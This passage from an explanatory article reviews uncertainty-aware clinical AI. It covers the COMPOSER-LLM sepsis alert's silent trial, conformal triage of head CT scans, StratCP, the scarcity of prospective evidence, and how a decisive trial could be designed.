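A later version, COMPOSER-LLM, sends uncertain cases to a language model that reads the patient's notes. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The system alerts automatically when the risk score exceeds 0.75. For scores between 0.5 and 0.75, the open-source model Mixtral 8x7B searches the notes for signs of sepsis and of 18 conditions that resemble it. A separate calculation ranks the 19 conditions by probability. The system then alerts if severe sepsis is among the top five and the language model finds a suspected bacterial infection. The conformal module still screens the inputs, but the 0.5–0.75 band is an ordinary score range with no conformal guarantee.

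The system ran live in both UCSD emergency departments from May 2024, but only in silent mode. Over six weeks and 754 patient visits, it caught 70.8% of septic patients, the same share as the original COMPOSER. The reported share of correct alerts was 58.2%, compared with 25.1% for the original, and false alarms were 0.0086 per patient-hour, compared with 0.034.

The scoring rule probably exaggerates this improvement. An alert for a septic patient counted as correct if severe sepsis was anywhere in the top five, but an alert for a non-septic patient counted as false only if severe sepsis ranked first. A non-septic patient with severe sepsis in second place could trigger an alert that did not count as a false alarm, so nurses would probably see more false alarms than the paper reports. No nurse or doctor saw the alerts, so the test could not show whether they would affect treatment or survival.

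Later work has not filled that gap. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* used COMPOSER's scores to sort patients into "possible" and "probable" sepsis, but did not test the alert. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and Quintero, 2026), a randomized trial from the UCSD group, assigned 66 emergency doctors to work as usual or to receive feedback from a language model on how well they had followed a sepsis-care standard. Compliance was 82.9% with feedback and 70.1% without it, but mortality among the 301 patients did not differ significantly. The trial did not test COMPOSER or any conformal method, but it shows that randomized sepsis research is feasible in these departments.

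### Selective prediction for head scans

A system called conformal triage applies selective prediction with a statistical guarantee to head CT scans at Massachusetts General Hospital. Its base model estimates the probability that each scan shows a serious abnormality, such as bleeding or a tumour. The system sorts scans into high-risk, low-risk and uncertain groups, and leaves the uncertain ones to a radiologist.

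The hospital chooses the largest acceptable share of normal scans in the high-risk group, such as 10%, and a confidence level, such as 95%. It then sets the probability cut-off for that group in three steps:

1. Run the model on labelled scans that represent the hospital's current patients.
2. Starting with a strict cut-off, count how many scans are above it and how many of those are normal. Use the counts to compute an upper confidence bound on the share of normal scans.
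3. Lower the cut-off gradually, and stop before the bound exceeds 10%.

If 200 scans are above the cut-off, at most 12 of them can be normal, because the bound allows for chance. If none are normal, 29 scans are enough. The hospital sets a second cut-off for the low-risk group in the same way, based on the share of scans in that group that are abnormal. Limiting that share to 5% requires at least 59 scans, even if none are abnormal.

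These limits apply to the answers that staff would act on, whereas ordinary conformal prediction has no separate guarantee for single-label sets. However, they don't cap the share of all abnormal scans that the system misses. If only 5% of patients have an abnormality, a system could label everyone low-risk and be right 95% of the time. A hospital therefore also needs to check how many abnormal scans end up in the low-risk group.

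The developers tested the system on stored scans, although they describe their work as a deployment. They used 3,000 of 9,122 consecutive examinations for calibration and the rest for testing. They wanted at least 90% of high-risk scans to be abnormal and at least 95% of low-risk scans to be normal. The system left 14% of scans uncertain, and only 5% of the high-risk group (8 scans) were normal. With a single cut-off that had the same 95% accuracy for low-risk scans, 45% of the high-risk group (233 scans) would have been normal.

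These percentages imply that the high-risk group shrank from about 520 scans to 160, and that the number of abnormal scans in it fell from about 285 to 150. The method therefore flagged fewer sick patients as well as raising fewer false alarms. Many of those sick patients presumably moved to the uncertain group. This may do little harm if radiologists read uncertain scans promptly, but the study did not measure reading times.

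The developers also applied the cut-offs to 827 scans that a senior neuroradiologist had carefully labelled. The high-risk group still met its target, but the low-risk group contained more abnormal scans than the guarantee allowed, which is the more dangerous error. The developers attribute this to the calibration labels, which came from routine radiology reports. Those labels were less reliable than the neuroradiologist's and probably recorded some abnormal scans as normal.

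An expert's hand-written rule for the same model was competitive on the 827 scans, where 92% of the scans it labelled high-risk were abnormal. On the larger collection, that share fell to 70%. Conformal triage gives a hospital a repeatable way to reset the cut-offs for a new group of patients, but the hospital needs representative labelled scans each time.

Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* describes StratCP, a newer method that applies the same principle to other diseases. StratCP limits the expected share of wrong answers among patients for whom the model gives a definite result. The other patients get prediction sets with their own coverage guarantee. The researchers evaluated it on eye disease and brain tumours, where it reduced the need for molecular tests, but it has not yet been tested in prospective trials.

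### How rare prospective evidence is

Most medical studies of conformal prediction still use stored records. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026), for example, classifies Parkinson's disease and related disorders from records that typically lack about three-quarters or more of the relevant entries. The researchers developed and evaluated their method on the same group of patients and call the analysis exploratory. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC* presents a prototype screen that shows doctors probabilities and prediction sets for patients with lung cancer.

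Silent trials are a step towards clinical use because they expose a system to the missing data and delays of a working hospital. *STEP* (2026) cites a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. The evaluations cover medical AI of all kinds, and by design they can't show whether a system's output changes what doctors do.

There is little evidence about how medical AI of any kind affects patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) examined every AI device that US regulators had cleared by early December 2025. HealthDay reports that only 2.5% were linked to registered prospective trials, and that three studies evaluated outcomes such as death, illness or readmission.

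Even fewer studies have tested how staff use a model's uncertainty estimates. Among 130 data-driven clinical tools in use or available by March 2024, 90 expressed some uncertainty, most often as a probability alone. Researchers had examined how an "unsure" answer affected later decisions for only one of these tools.

### What a decisive trial would compare

To measure what COMPOSER's conformal module adds, a trial would need to compare two versions of the alert that differ only in that module. A third group without any alert would show the effect of the whole system. Because nurses and doctors learn from alerts and treat many patients, randomizing departments or time periods would be better than randomizing individual patients.

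A trial would need about 8,100 septic patients in two equal groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 11.4% to 9.5%, and more if it randomized by department. At the rate seen after COMPOSER's launch, the two UCSD departments would take almost three years to treat that many. If the module accounted for half of the benefit, a trial of the module alone would need more than 30,000 patients.

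False alarms, time to antibiotics and unnecessary antibiotic treatment would be more practical main outcomes. The trial would have to include patients without sepsis, since false alarms harm them most. Researchers could start with a silent trial that records the score COMPOSER would have given each patient marked indeterminate, then count the false alarms the module prevented and the septic patients it missed.

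The fairest trial of conformal selective prediction would compare it with the same base model using an ordinary probability cut-off, set to refer the same number of patients to a doctor. Otherwise, the conformal version might look safer only because it refers more of the difficult cases. The trial would also need to follow the referred patients, because correctly flagging a scan as uncertain does the patient little good if nobody looks at it in time.
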